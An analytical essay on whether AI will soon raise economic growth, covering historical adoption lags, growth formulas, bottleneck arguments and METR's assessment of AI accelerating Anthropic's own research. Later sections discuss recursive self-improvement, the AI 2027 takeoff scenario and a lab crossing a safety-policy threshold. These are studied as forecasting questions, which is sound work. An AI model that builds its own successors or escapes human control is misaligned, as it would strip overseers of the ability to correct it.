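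Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the United States was moving from investment to a "harvest phase", as Fortune (2026) reported. He also co-founded an AI consulting firm, as The Decoder notes. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was unconvinced and wrote that AI might or might not have a J-curve.

### Electric motors and computers

The best-known precedent is electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David (1990) replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

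Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 and opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. By 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and about 3% of homes had electric light (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). About as much time had passed since those inventions as had passed between the first memory chips and microprocessors of 1969 and 1970 and David's writing.

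Factories built for steam had one large engine that turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor, or used a few motors to drive groups of machines. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, in light, single-storey buildings with no heavy shafts overhead. But it rarely paid to scrap a steam-era factory that still worked, and few architects and engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory.

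David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the electric share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, but it grew by more than 5% a year over the next ten years. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Computers followed a similar path, and the productivity boom of the 1990s made David's comparison of computers to electricity look prescient.

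David and Wright attribute only part of the delay to slow factory owners. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms only after 1914–17, as power stations grew larger and more efficient. The end of mass immigration from Europe then made labour expensive, which encouraged firms to reorganise. So the technology of 1900 was still unfinished when factories were slow to adopt it, and the same may be true of the AI of 2026.

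The precedents also support a longer lag than Amodei has in mind. If AI's benefits took as long to arrive as electricity's did after the first power stations, they would come in the 2060s, or in the late 2040s with the microprocessor's lag. Even then the adjustment may not be over, since Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) found that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level once hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software were counted.

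### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

People who expect adoption to catch up soon must explain why AI should spread faster than electricity did. One of their several reasons is that AI is software. An insurer can use a model without rebuilding its offices, and a developer can install Claude Code without help.

Price also affects adoption. Factories electrified faster once power was cheap, and AI of any given ability tends to become cheaper as smaller models match older, larger ones. Total bills can still rise, because agents do much more work per request. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, which most employers would find hard to justify.

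Unlike electric motors, AI can also help install itself. An agent can draft a missing procedure or write the software that connects two databases. But it can't approve its own access or accept liability, so those steps limit how much time it saves. If a project needs eight months of technical work and four months of approvals, and agents make the technical work ten times faster, the total falls from twelve months to about five.

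Finally, use has already grown very quickly. ChatGPT went from one million users in 2022 to more than 800 million a week about three years later. Simo says in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that this outpaced the internet. But weekly user counts don't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe from someone who delegates a day's work. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence because customers had to pay, and by Amodei's account it grew about tenfold in each of 2024 and 2025. Much of that demand came from programmers, though, and their experience may not carry over to everyone else.

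### Why coding went first

A bank's programmers and accountants need approval from the same lawyers, security team and purchasing department to adopt new tools. Yet programming changed within about two years, while most other office work changed much less, so slow management alone can't explain the difference.

OpenAI's data on its business customers show that coding-related messages from staff outside engineering, IT and research grew by an average of 36% in six months, according to Adapt's *OpenAI enterprise AI report*. Adapt, a software vendor, concludes that business users get value mainly from technical tasks such as coding and underuse the advanced tools for other work. These users already had access to the product, so procurement wasn't stopping them from using those tools.

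Programmers adopt new tools sooner than most customers, partly because they hear about them early, can often install them without asking and can build whatever is missing. Amodei says individual developers and start-ups take up a product many months before a large food company does. The lag view requires this kind of difference in adoption.

Other explanations concern what the models can do. Code is text, and software can test whether a program works, so AI companies can train models on huge numbers of automatically checked attempts. Amodei is most confident about tasks with checkable results and a little less sure about work that is harder to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thinks skills are already carrying over from the first kind of task to the second.

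Much office work also involves clicking through programs designed for people, which Amodei names as one of the obstacles to deployment. By early 2026, scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, but he thought the models still had to become more reliable. Patel agrees that they were not good enough at this.

Patel suggests that a codebase also helps by serving as a written memory, which an agent can read in minutes but a new programmer would take months to absorb. Amodei takes this as evidence that models don't need to learn on the job if they can read what they need, but people in few other occupations write down so much of what they know.

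The most convincing defence of the lag view combines these advantages. Over several decades, programmers built automatic tests, complete records of every change and routines for reviewing each other's work. They built these for their own benefit, but AI agents need them too. In J-curve terms, software teams had already made much of the hidden investment that accountants and claims handlers are only starting to make.

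Even if this defence is right, Patel has a point, because a capable new employee can manage in an office with poor records and no automatic checks. The two sides then disagree mainly about how much reorganisation each job needs, and whether reorganising would cost less than waiting for a better model.

Coding, where adoption was fastest, also shows that work habits can change much faster than productivity. Amodei says models write 90% of the code at Anthropic and some other companies, but he calls that "a very weak criterion". He put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20% in early 2026, up from about 5% six months before.

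### Observations that would refute it

Dates alone don't provide a clean test of the claim that adoption will soon catch up. Daveshap expected three to five years of integration work from late 2025, so his version would look doubtful if most firms had still seen little benefit by the end of 2030. Amodei's five years start only when a "country of geniuses" exists, so he could say that they haven't begun.

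Following firms that keep the same model for several years would be more informative. If slow reorganisation is the main obstacle, their results should keep improving as staff learn and processes change. If the gains level off within months and resume only when a better model arrives, the model was the constraint. Few firms keep a model that long because AI companies replace theirs so often, but a firm could do so deliberately by hosting the model itself.

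New companies are another test of the lag view, because they have no old systems or established routines to work around. If the view is right, accounting and insurance firms founded around agents should soon need far fewer staff per customer than their older rivals. If they still need about as many after several years, the slowness of established companies can't be what is holding AI back.

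## The case that adoption stays slow however able the models become

Even a new accounting firm built around AI agents, without its rivals' old software, would need licensed accountants to sign its work, clients who trusted it and a tax office to process its returns. A better model would supply none of these. Several computer scientists and economists think such limits will spread AI's economic effects over decades, including some who expect the models themselves to improve about as fast as the AI companies say.

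### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known name in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect it to spread through society much as earlier tools did. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor.

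*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of AI into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use grows and people change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate this with software. The LLM came first, then code editors built on it, then individuals who made simple apps for themselves. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a new model can appear every few months while hospitals and courts take decades to reorganise.

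Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arrive when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the system. For example, a model that redesigned itself would still have no licence to prescribe drugs.

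*AGI is not a milestone*, a newsletter essay from May 2025, argues that AGI is not a threshold with sudden effects. A company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on, and industries would still need many complementary inventions before they could use it. On this view, Brockman's suggestion that Astra may mark the creation of AGI could be right without affecting next year's economy.

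Narayanan had not shortened his timescale by 2026. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, he said the effects would come "over a period of decades, not months or years". But his and Kapoor's case for slow adoption rests partly on doubts about what the models can do. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, an incoherent idea, and their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 on why AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

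### Predicting the technology and predicting its effects

People in the AI industry tend to predict both that AI will improve very fast and that it will transform the world. In November 2026 the writer Richard Hanania separated the two predictions. He thinks they have clearly been right about the improvement, which makes the absence of growth and job losses more puzzling to him. He therefore doesn't trust them as much on the technology's effects as on the technology itself.

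Kokotajlo, who is at the AI Futures Project, wrote an essay in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and he agreed that they did.

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado recalls that as a teenager he watched a clip of a surfer over a dial-up modem, at about one frame per second, and decided that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he says he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth.

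### Cowen's slow take-off

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen (2025), an economist at George Mason University, guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. He says that none of his reasons for expecting a slow take-off depends on pessimism about the models, and he takes his expectations of the technology from people who work on it.

One argument for slow adoption is that people will limit the pace. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines will depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes a similar argument. He thinks AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution, but he expects less growth than Silicon Valley does because clinical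 trials take years however many compounds AI invents.

Cowen also uses the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the worst performer limits how well the whole team does. Suppose an insurance claim comes out right only if a model and a clerk both do their parts correctly, and the clerk does so 90% of the time. Cutting the model's error rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the share of correct claims only from 85.5% to 89.9%. Cowen concludes that much of the extra intelligence in later models will go to waste when they work with people.

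The same numbers give the insurer a good reason to remove the clerk, because an AI model that is right 99.9% of the time would do better alone if it could also do the clerk's part that well. So the O-ring model predicts slow gains only where the human has to stay because the law requires it, customers insist on it, or the AI can't do that part of the work.

Cowen also notes that new technologies have usually spread more slowly than the best-informed observers expected, and that American growth has stayed close to 2% a year through enormous technical change. His forecast of an extra half a percentage point a year is modest. After 30 years, growth of 2.5% would leave people only about 16% richer than growth of 2%, though Cowen says compounding would make the world very different in a few decades.

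### How one formula gives 0.66% and 6.8%

Other economists have tried to calculate the effect instead of guessing it. Their usual starting point is Hulten's theorem, a result about how improvements in one part of an economy affect the total. For small improvements, in the form used for AI,

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If a task accounts for 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 0.2%. Other changes within the industry don't affect this figure, even if they are dramatic for the people who work there.

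Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, applied this formula to AI in 2024. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
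| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Product: TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain a year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy that changes, which for Acemoglu is 20% × 23%, or 4.6%. The other two give the saving on each task. Employers save 27% of the labour cost, and labour makes up 53.5% of the value, so the task becomes about 14.4% cheaper overall. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

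Aghion and Bunel use a higher value than Acemoglu for every input, and the differences multiply, so no single input explains the gap between their estimates. Using their figure for exposed tasks alone would raise Acemoglu's result to only about 2%. Acemoglu's figure is also not typical of economists. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two forecasts from 2023, one by Goldman Sachs economists of an extra 1.5% a year and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek of 2.8%.

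Acemoglu's low estimate is also weak evidence that adoption would be slow for any model, because his inputs depend on what models can do. The magazine article *Eureka all day long* (2025) notes that his figure of roughly 5% of tasks rests partly on research from 2023, long before agents could finish a week's work. He remains doubtful about the models' capability, and suggests in an exchange reprinted in Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that AI laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

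### Tasks that stay slow

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang in The Gradient, offers a different calculation for far more capable AI. It describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction. Think-pieces can't substitute for buildings, so the economy may only double in size.

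The doubling is easy to check if each activity takes half of all working hours and people want the two products in fixed proportions. What used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours of building and half an hour of writing, so the same workforce can produce 1.98 times as much. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *a* times faster, and workers can move freely to the rest, output grows by a factor of

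1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*)

Even infinitely fast AI can't speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the original hours spent on the part AI speeds up. Once AI has sped up the writing, building takes up 99% of the remaining hours, so making writing another 100 times faster speeds up the whole job by only 1%. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. Cowen thinks it already holds in the United States, where slow, heavily regulated or subsidised sectors account for much of GDP.

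| Share of work AI speeds up | Output if that work becomes 10 times faster | Output if that work takes no time | Annual growth if the no-time case arrives over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 16.6% |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times | 36% |

These are upper limits for a simple economy without new machines or new ideas, but they show how much depends on the last few tasks. Extending automation from half of the work to nine-tenths matters far more than making the automated half faster.

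Arguments about growth therefore depend mostly on estimates of how much of the economy AI can affect. An Oxford researcher writes in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times) that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20%, since these sectors make up about 20% of the American and British economies. If people didn't want twice as many legal documents and bank services, the gain would be closer to 11%. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, makes the same point with farming, where another doubling of productivity would barely raise GDP.

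Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the unautomated tasks "weak links" and thinks they will delay AI's effects but not prevent them (*AI and Our Economic Future*, 2026). American income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he says it could grow by more than 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the nearer-term implication in its title. Jones finished his article before taking leave to work for Anthropic at the end of June 2026.

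### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

The clearest recent statement of this view is *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas. Imas is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Both accept nearly everything that AI companies claim about their models, and say that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this is very uncertain and not a forecast.

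Amodei, by contrast, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires only 4.7% growth a year, while Amodei's range would make a country between four and eight times as rich. Moll and Imas's own baseline is high by ordinary standards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth of less than 2% a year over the next decade, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*.

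They don't think economic theory rules out Amodei's figure. In a standard textbook model, machines that replace workers remove labour as a limit on growth, and growth can explode. But several conditions have to hold at once. Automation has to be fast in every part of the economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces, somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to make it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technological progress accelerates sharply.

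The condition about spending matters most for a highly capable AI. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services, such as ballet performances, whose value depends partly on human involvement. A robot that danced perfectly wouldn't automate this work, because its performance would be a different product. As other things got cheaper, people might spend more of their income on this sector. Patel wonders whether humans serving other humans could ever be a large part of the economy, and there is no evidence from a society rich enough to settle the question.

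The growth that automation produces also depends on investment. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* reports that in a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds to automation. Anthropic's own *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, reaches 15% growth only in its extreme scenario.

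A list of necessary conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is if readers treat the conditions as independent. Five independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, would all hold only 17% of the time. These conditions aren't independent, because an AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere.

Moll and Imas have pointed readers to a bet that growth in US real GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. In EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*, the economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against growth reaching that level. The bet is a poor test of their baseline, because they would win it even if the economy grew by 12% a year.

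### Could AGI remove the bottlenecks?

Acemoglu's formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which applies to small changes. It is therefore useful for the modest AI he had in mind but misleading for AGI, which would replace most human work. Suppose every task is exposed to AI and profitable to automate, and labour becomes free. The formula then gives a gain of 53.5% over ten years, or about 4.4% a year. It can never give more, because costs can't fall by more than labour's share of them. But when costs fall by 53.5%, each dollar buys 2.15 times as much, which is a gain of 115%, even before counting the extra machines that firms would build with the savings.

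Hulten's formula also takes the list of tasks as given. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare possible effects of AI to those of the light bulb and the microscope. Electric light raised productivity as people installed it, and then the gains stopped. The microscope helped scientists make further discoveries, so its effect on growth lasted longer. Hulten's formula can account for a one-time gain like that from electric light, but not for continuing growth from new discoveries.

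Economic models that do include discovery have a related weakness. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* discusses one in which the stock of ideas *Q* grows by *q̄R*^λ*Q*^φ a year, where *R* is research effort and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Economists fit such parameters to more than 40 years of data from before capable AI. If AI makes it easier to find and combine earlier work, φ may rise, and a forecast that holds it fixed would then be too low.

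History can support either side here as well. Growth in the United States has usually been near 2% a year since the late 19th century, even as electricity and computers spread. Over a longer period, however, world growth has accelerated. *Eureka all day long* puts it at 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% from 1700 to 1820 and 2.8% in the 20th century. Which record people use depends on whether they think AI resembles computers or the start of industry.

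A more direct reply is that AGI could do the remaining tasks. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a human can, including managing other AIs. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing whatever the models can't yet do, then train on the recordings, and robotics is attracting heavy investment. If robots learn to build, construction will no longer be the bottleneck in Ramani and Wang's example.

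This argument works better for some bottlenecks than for others. Greater ability helps directly with physical work and research. It helps less with drug approval, although an AI that predicted which drugs would fail could give regulators better candidates, and so get more useful medicines to patients without shortening any trial. Governments can also change slow rules, and might do so if the benefits of speed were large enough. Greater ability does not change a preference for human dancers. So theahura is right about much of the list but wrong to reduce the dispute to capability alone.

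The speed of automation may matter more than any permanent limit on it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that arguments from bottlenecks often still allow AI to make the economy much larger, which means fast growth if automation happens quickly. By the formula above, making 30% of work instantaneous raises output by 43%. That adds 1.8% a year if it takes 20 years, but about 20% a year if it takes two. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports growth above 20% in its own model with only 30% of tasks automated. Moll and Imas's argument therefore requires slow adoption as well as some tasks that are hard to automate. The evidence for slow adoption comes mainly from earlier technologies, which couldn't help with their own adoption.

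### What weak growth says about the date of AGI

Suppose Cowen is right that even very capable AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth. Growth of 2% in 2026 would then be about as likely if AGI were two years away as if it were twenty, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A sceptic couldn't infer from a weak economy that AGI is distant, even if it is, and an optimist who predicts AGI soon couldn't expect GDP to confirm it.

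This weakens Patel's argument less than it would weaken one based on GDP, because he relies on revenue. Suppose AI takes over work for which employers now pay $1 trillion a year, and AI companies charge $900 billion for it, about what it costs them to provide. Their revenue would be enormous, but the saving would be only $100 billion, or about 0.3% of output in a $30 trillion economy. Slow construction and a shortage of ballet dancers can keep national growth low, but they don't stop employers from using AI for bookkeeping when it's cheaper.

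The slow-adoption view can explain the missing revenue only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms themselves take decades to put new tools to use. This is much easier to believe of hospitals and courts than of a software company that can install an agent in an afternoon. Low sales to customers who are free to buy, and have good reasons to, would still be evidence against the models' capability.

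## The case that AGI could come before the economy shows it

A company's sales can't reflect models it hasn't released. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that were still internal when METR reported on them in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They scored better than any model available to the public. Some forecasters and AI lab researchers expect the gap between internal and public models to widen until a company has AGI while the rest of the economy has changed little.

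### Automating AI research first

The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. Its agents take over coding first, then more of the research, and each generation helps build the next one sooner. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within a year of fully automated coding (quoted in Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*).

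AI research could be automated early because much of it is programming and software can score many of the results. AI laboratories can also use their own models as soon as they work, whereas an insurer may spend months approving an agent for claims. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". If a model could match them, its owner could run thousands or millions of copies. On this view, adoption by ordinary firms is a poor indicator of how close AGI is.

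Laboratories still depend on customers for funding. More revenue means more money for computing power, as *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) points out, and a laboratory with poor sales can rely on investors only while they expect a return. Some of the work is also hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

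### When the loop sustains itself

Faster research doesn't necessarily keep getting faster. If AI doubled a laboratory's pace once, the laboratory would make two years of progress every year from then on, with no further acceleration. Runaway progress requires each improvement to speed up the next one by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes through a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. Cunningham, who compiled the growth forecasts mentioned earlier, wrote it with eight other economists. In a METR note (2026), he and a co-author say they want to forecast capabilities, and in particular to know whether to expect an acceleration.

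The result of such a model depends on the exponents λ and φ in Coey's formula for the growth of ideas, *q̄R*^λ*Q*^φ a year. If AI does all the research and its effort *R* rises in proportion to the stock of ideas *Q*, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to *Q*^(λ + φ − 1). This rate keeps rising if λ + φ is more than 1, and falls if it is less.

Experiments also need computing power, which better software alone doesn't provide. If effort is *Q*^α*K*^(1 − α), where *K* is a fixed amount of computing power, progress accelerates only if αλ + φ is more than 1. With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, for example, the sum is 1.3 if research needs only AI labour (α = 1), so progress accelerates. If α is 0.55, the sum is 0.94 and progress slows, even though the AI is just as good. More computing power would keep progress going in the second case, but somebody would have to pay for it.

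Nobody has measured these parameters well for research done by AI. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, as he writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best public evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied internal benchmark scores, records of training and computing power, and the company's own estimates of how much AI helped. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models.

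The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes benchmarks that aren't public. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

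METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, almost every version still gave roughly a twofold speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

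METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 on the index, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

Most of that help goes to human researchers. One told METR that people were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says of a model that could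 design its own successor, "We are not there yet". But METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Twelvefold productivity and doubled progress

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

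Researchers had already questioned such surveys. When Anthropic's staff reported fourfold productivity gains in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the survey question and how long staff had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

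A rough formula from Greenblatt shows how far apart the polls and the index are. He suggests the pace of AI progress rises with the speed-up in researchers' work to the power 0.55, multiplied by any extra computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stayed on its old trend and everyone really worked 12 times as fast, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, about twice METR's estimate.

A more plausible answer comes from Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Suppose coding was half of a researcher's job, the other half didn't change, and output is the square root of the product of the two. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive, which makes progress 1.8 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. This is close to METR's figure, but that may be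 luck. Models often write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people are tempted to build things they don't much need when code is easy to produce.

### Evidence outsiders can't check

METR's report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He says publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster.

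The missing material might not have resolved the question. According to METR's own summary, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed, although most of those on the project came to believe that progress had doubled.

Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI was speeding up research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may impress investors. But its safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it put the speed-up below a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and that Anthropic said in a later share-sale filing that it had crossed that threshold.

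The philosopher Toby Ord questions the published scores because the Mythos models came from a much larger training run than their predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he puts progress at about 1.4 times the old rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic didn't remove, and METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it can't persuade anyone who wants to check the evidence themselves.

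The table shows how long Anthropic would take, under each estimate, to match five years of progress at its old rate, assuming the new pace stays constant.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the old rate | Time for five years of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading of the scores | 1.4 times | 3.6 years |
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | 2.9 years |
| METR's estimate from the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.6 years (1.8 to 3.3) |
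| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | 2.5 years (1.7 to 3.8) |

Even Ord's figure would shorten a five-year wait by more than a year if it applied to the abilities AGI needs.

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. If it was catching up, the pace should fall once it has to find new methods. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026 and says he was seriously wrong.

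### How much more money explains

Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growing inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the progress is still real, but its pace will be hard to sustain because a company can't increase its spending at the same rate forever.

Inputs matter to the long-run trend. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used for training has doubled every six months, while staff, data and investment have also grown. In a simple model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of time horizons. However, the model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments, which rules out a feedback loop driven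 by software alone.

Steady growth in inputs cannot explain why the pace of progress nearly doubled. Some input must have started growing faster, and METR has ruled out training compute. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, suggests that it was inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. Anthropic uses inference compute when agents write software, design experiments or generate training data, and every leading laboratory now uses far more of it than before.

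If so, AI and money are the same cause, because the company buys research labour by paying to run more copies of its models. *Iron Makes Iron* calls this "weak recursion" and compares it to smiths using iron tools to make more iron. "Strong recursion" would mean AI that could plan and build its successor by itself, and the essay finds almost no evidence of that at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Weak recursion could still lead to AGI, but if running the agents is the main cost, this route depends on revenue after all. Suppose each doubling of research speed requires ten times as much spending on agents. Two doublings would raise that spending from $1 billion a year to $100 billion, and few investors would pay that for long without sales to match. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times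 and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

### Could the models invent what they lack?

Faster AI research leads to AGI only if it produces the abilities the models lack. Patel doubts that models could invent continual learning without already having it.

An inventor doesn't need to have the ability they are trying to invent, though. Programmers who were mediocre at chess wrote programs that beat the world champion. Research on continual learning is also largely writing code and running experiments, which the models do comparatively well. METR's evaluation-design task suggests they are worse at deciding which experiments are worth running.

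People can make those decisions for now. If Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 years for human-level continual learning assumed the old pace of research, and that research has sped up as much as the rise in Anthropic's test scores, the estimate would shrink to about 2.5 to 5 years. His doubt is therefore a better argument against an intelligence explosion inside a sealed data centre than against AI making AGI arrive sooner. But Anthropic's scores cover mostly tasks with checkable results, so they may not track progress on continual learning, where nobody knows how to test a solution.

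### Practice and the Goodhart Singularity

Reed's objection would hold even if AI did all the research. He argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that the laboratories lack the material models would need to practise most jobs. Programmers left huge amounts of code online, and code is the work itself, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

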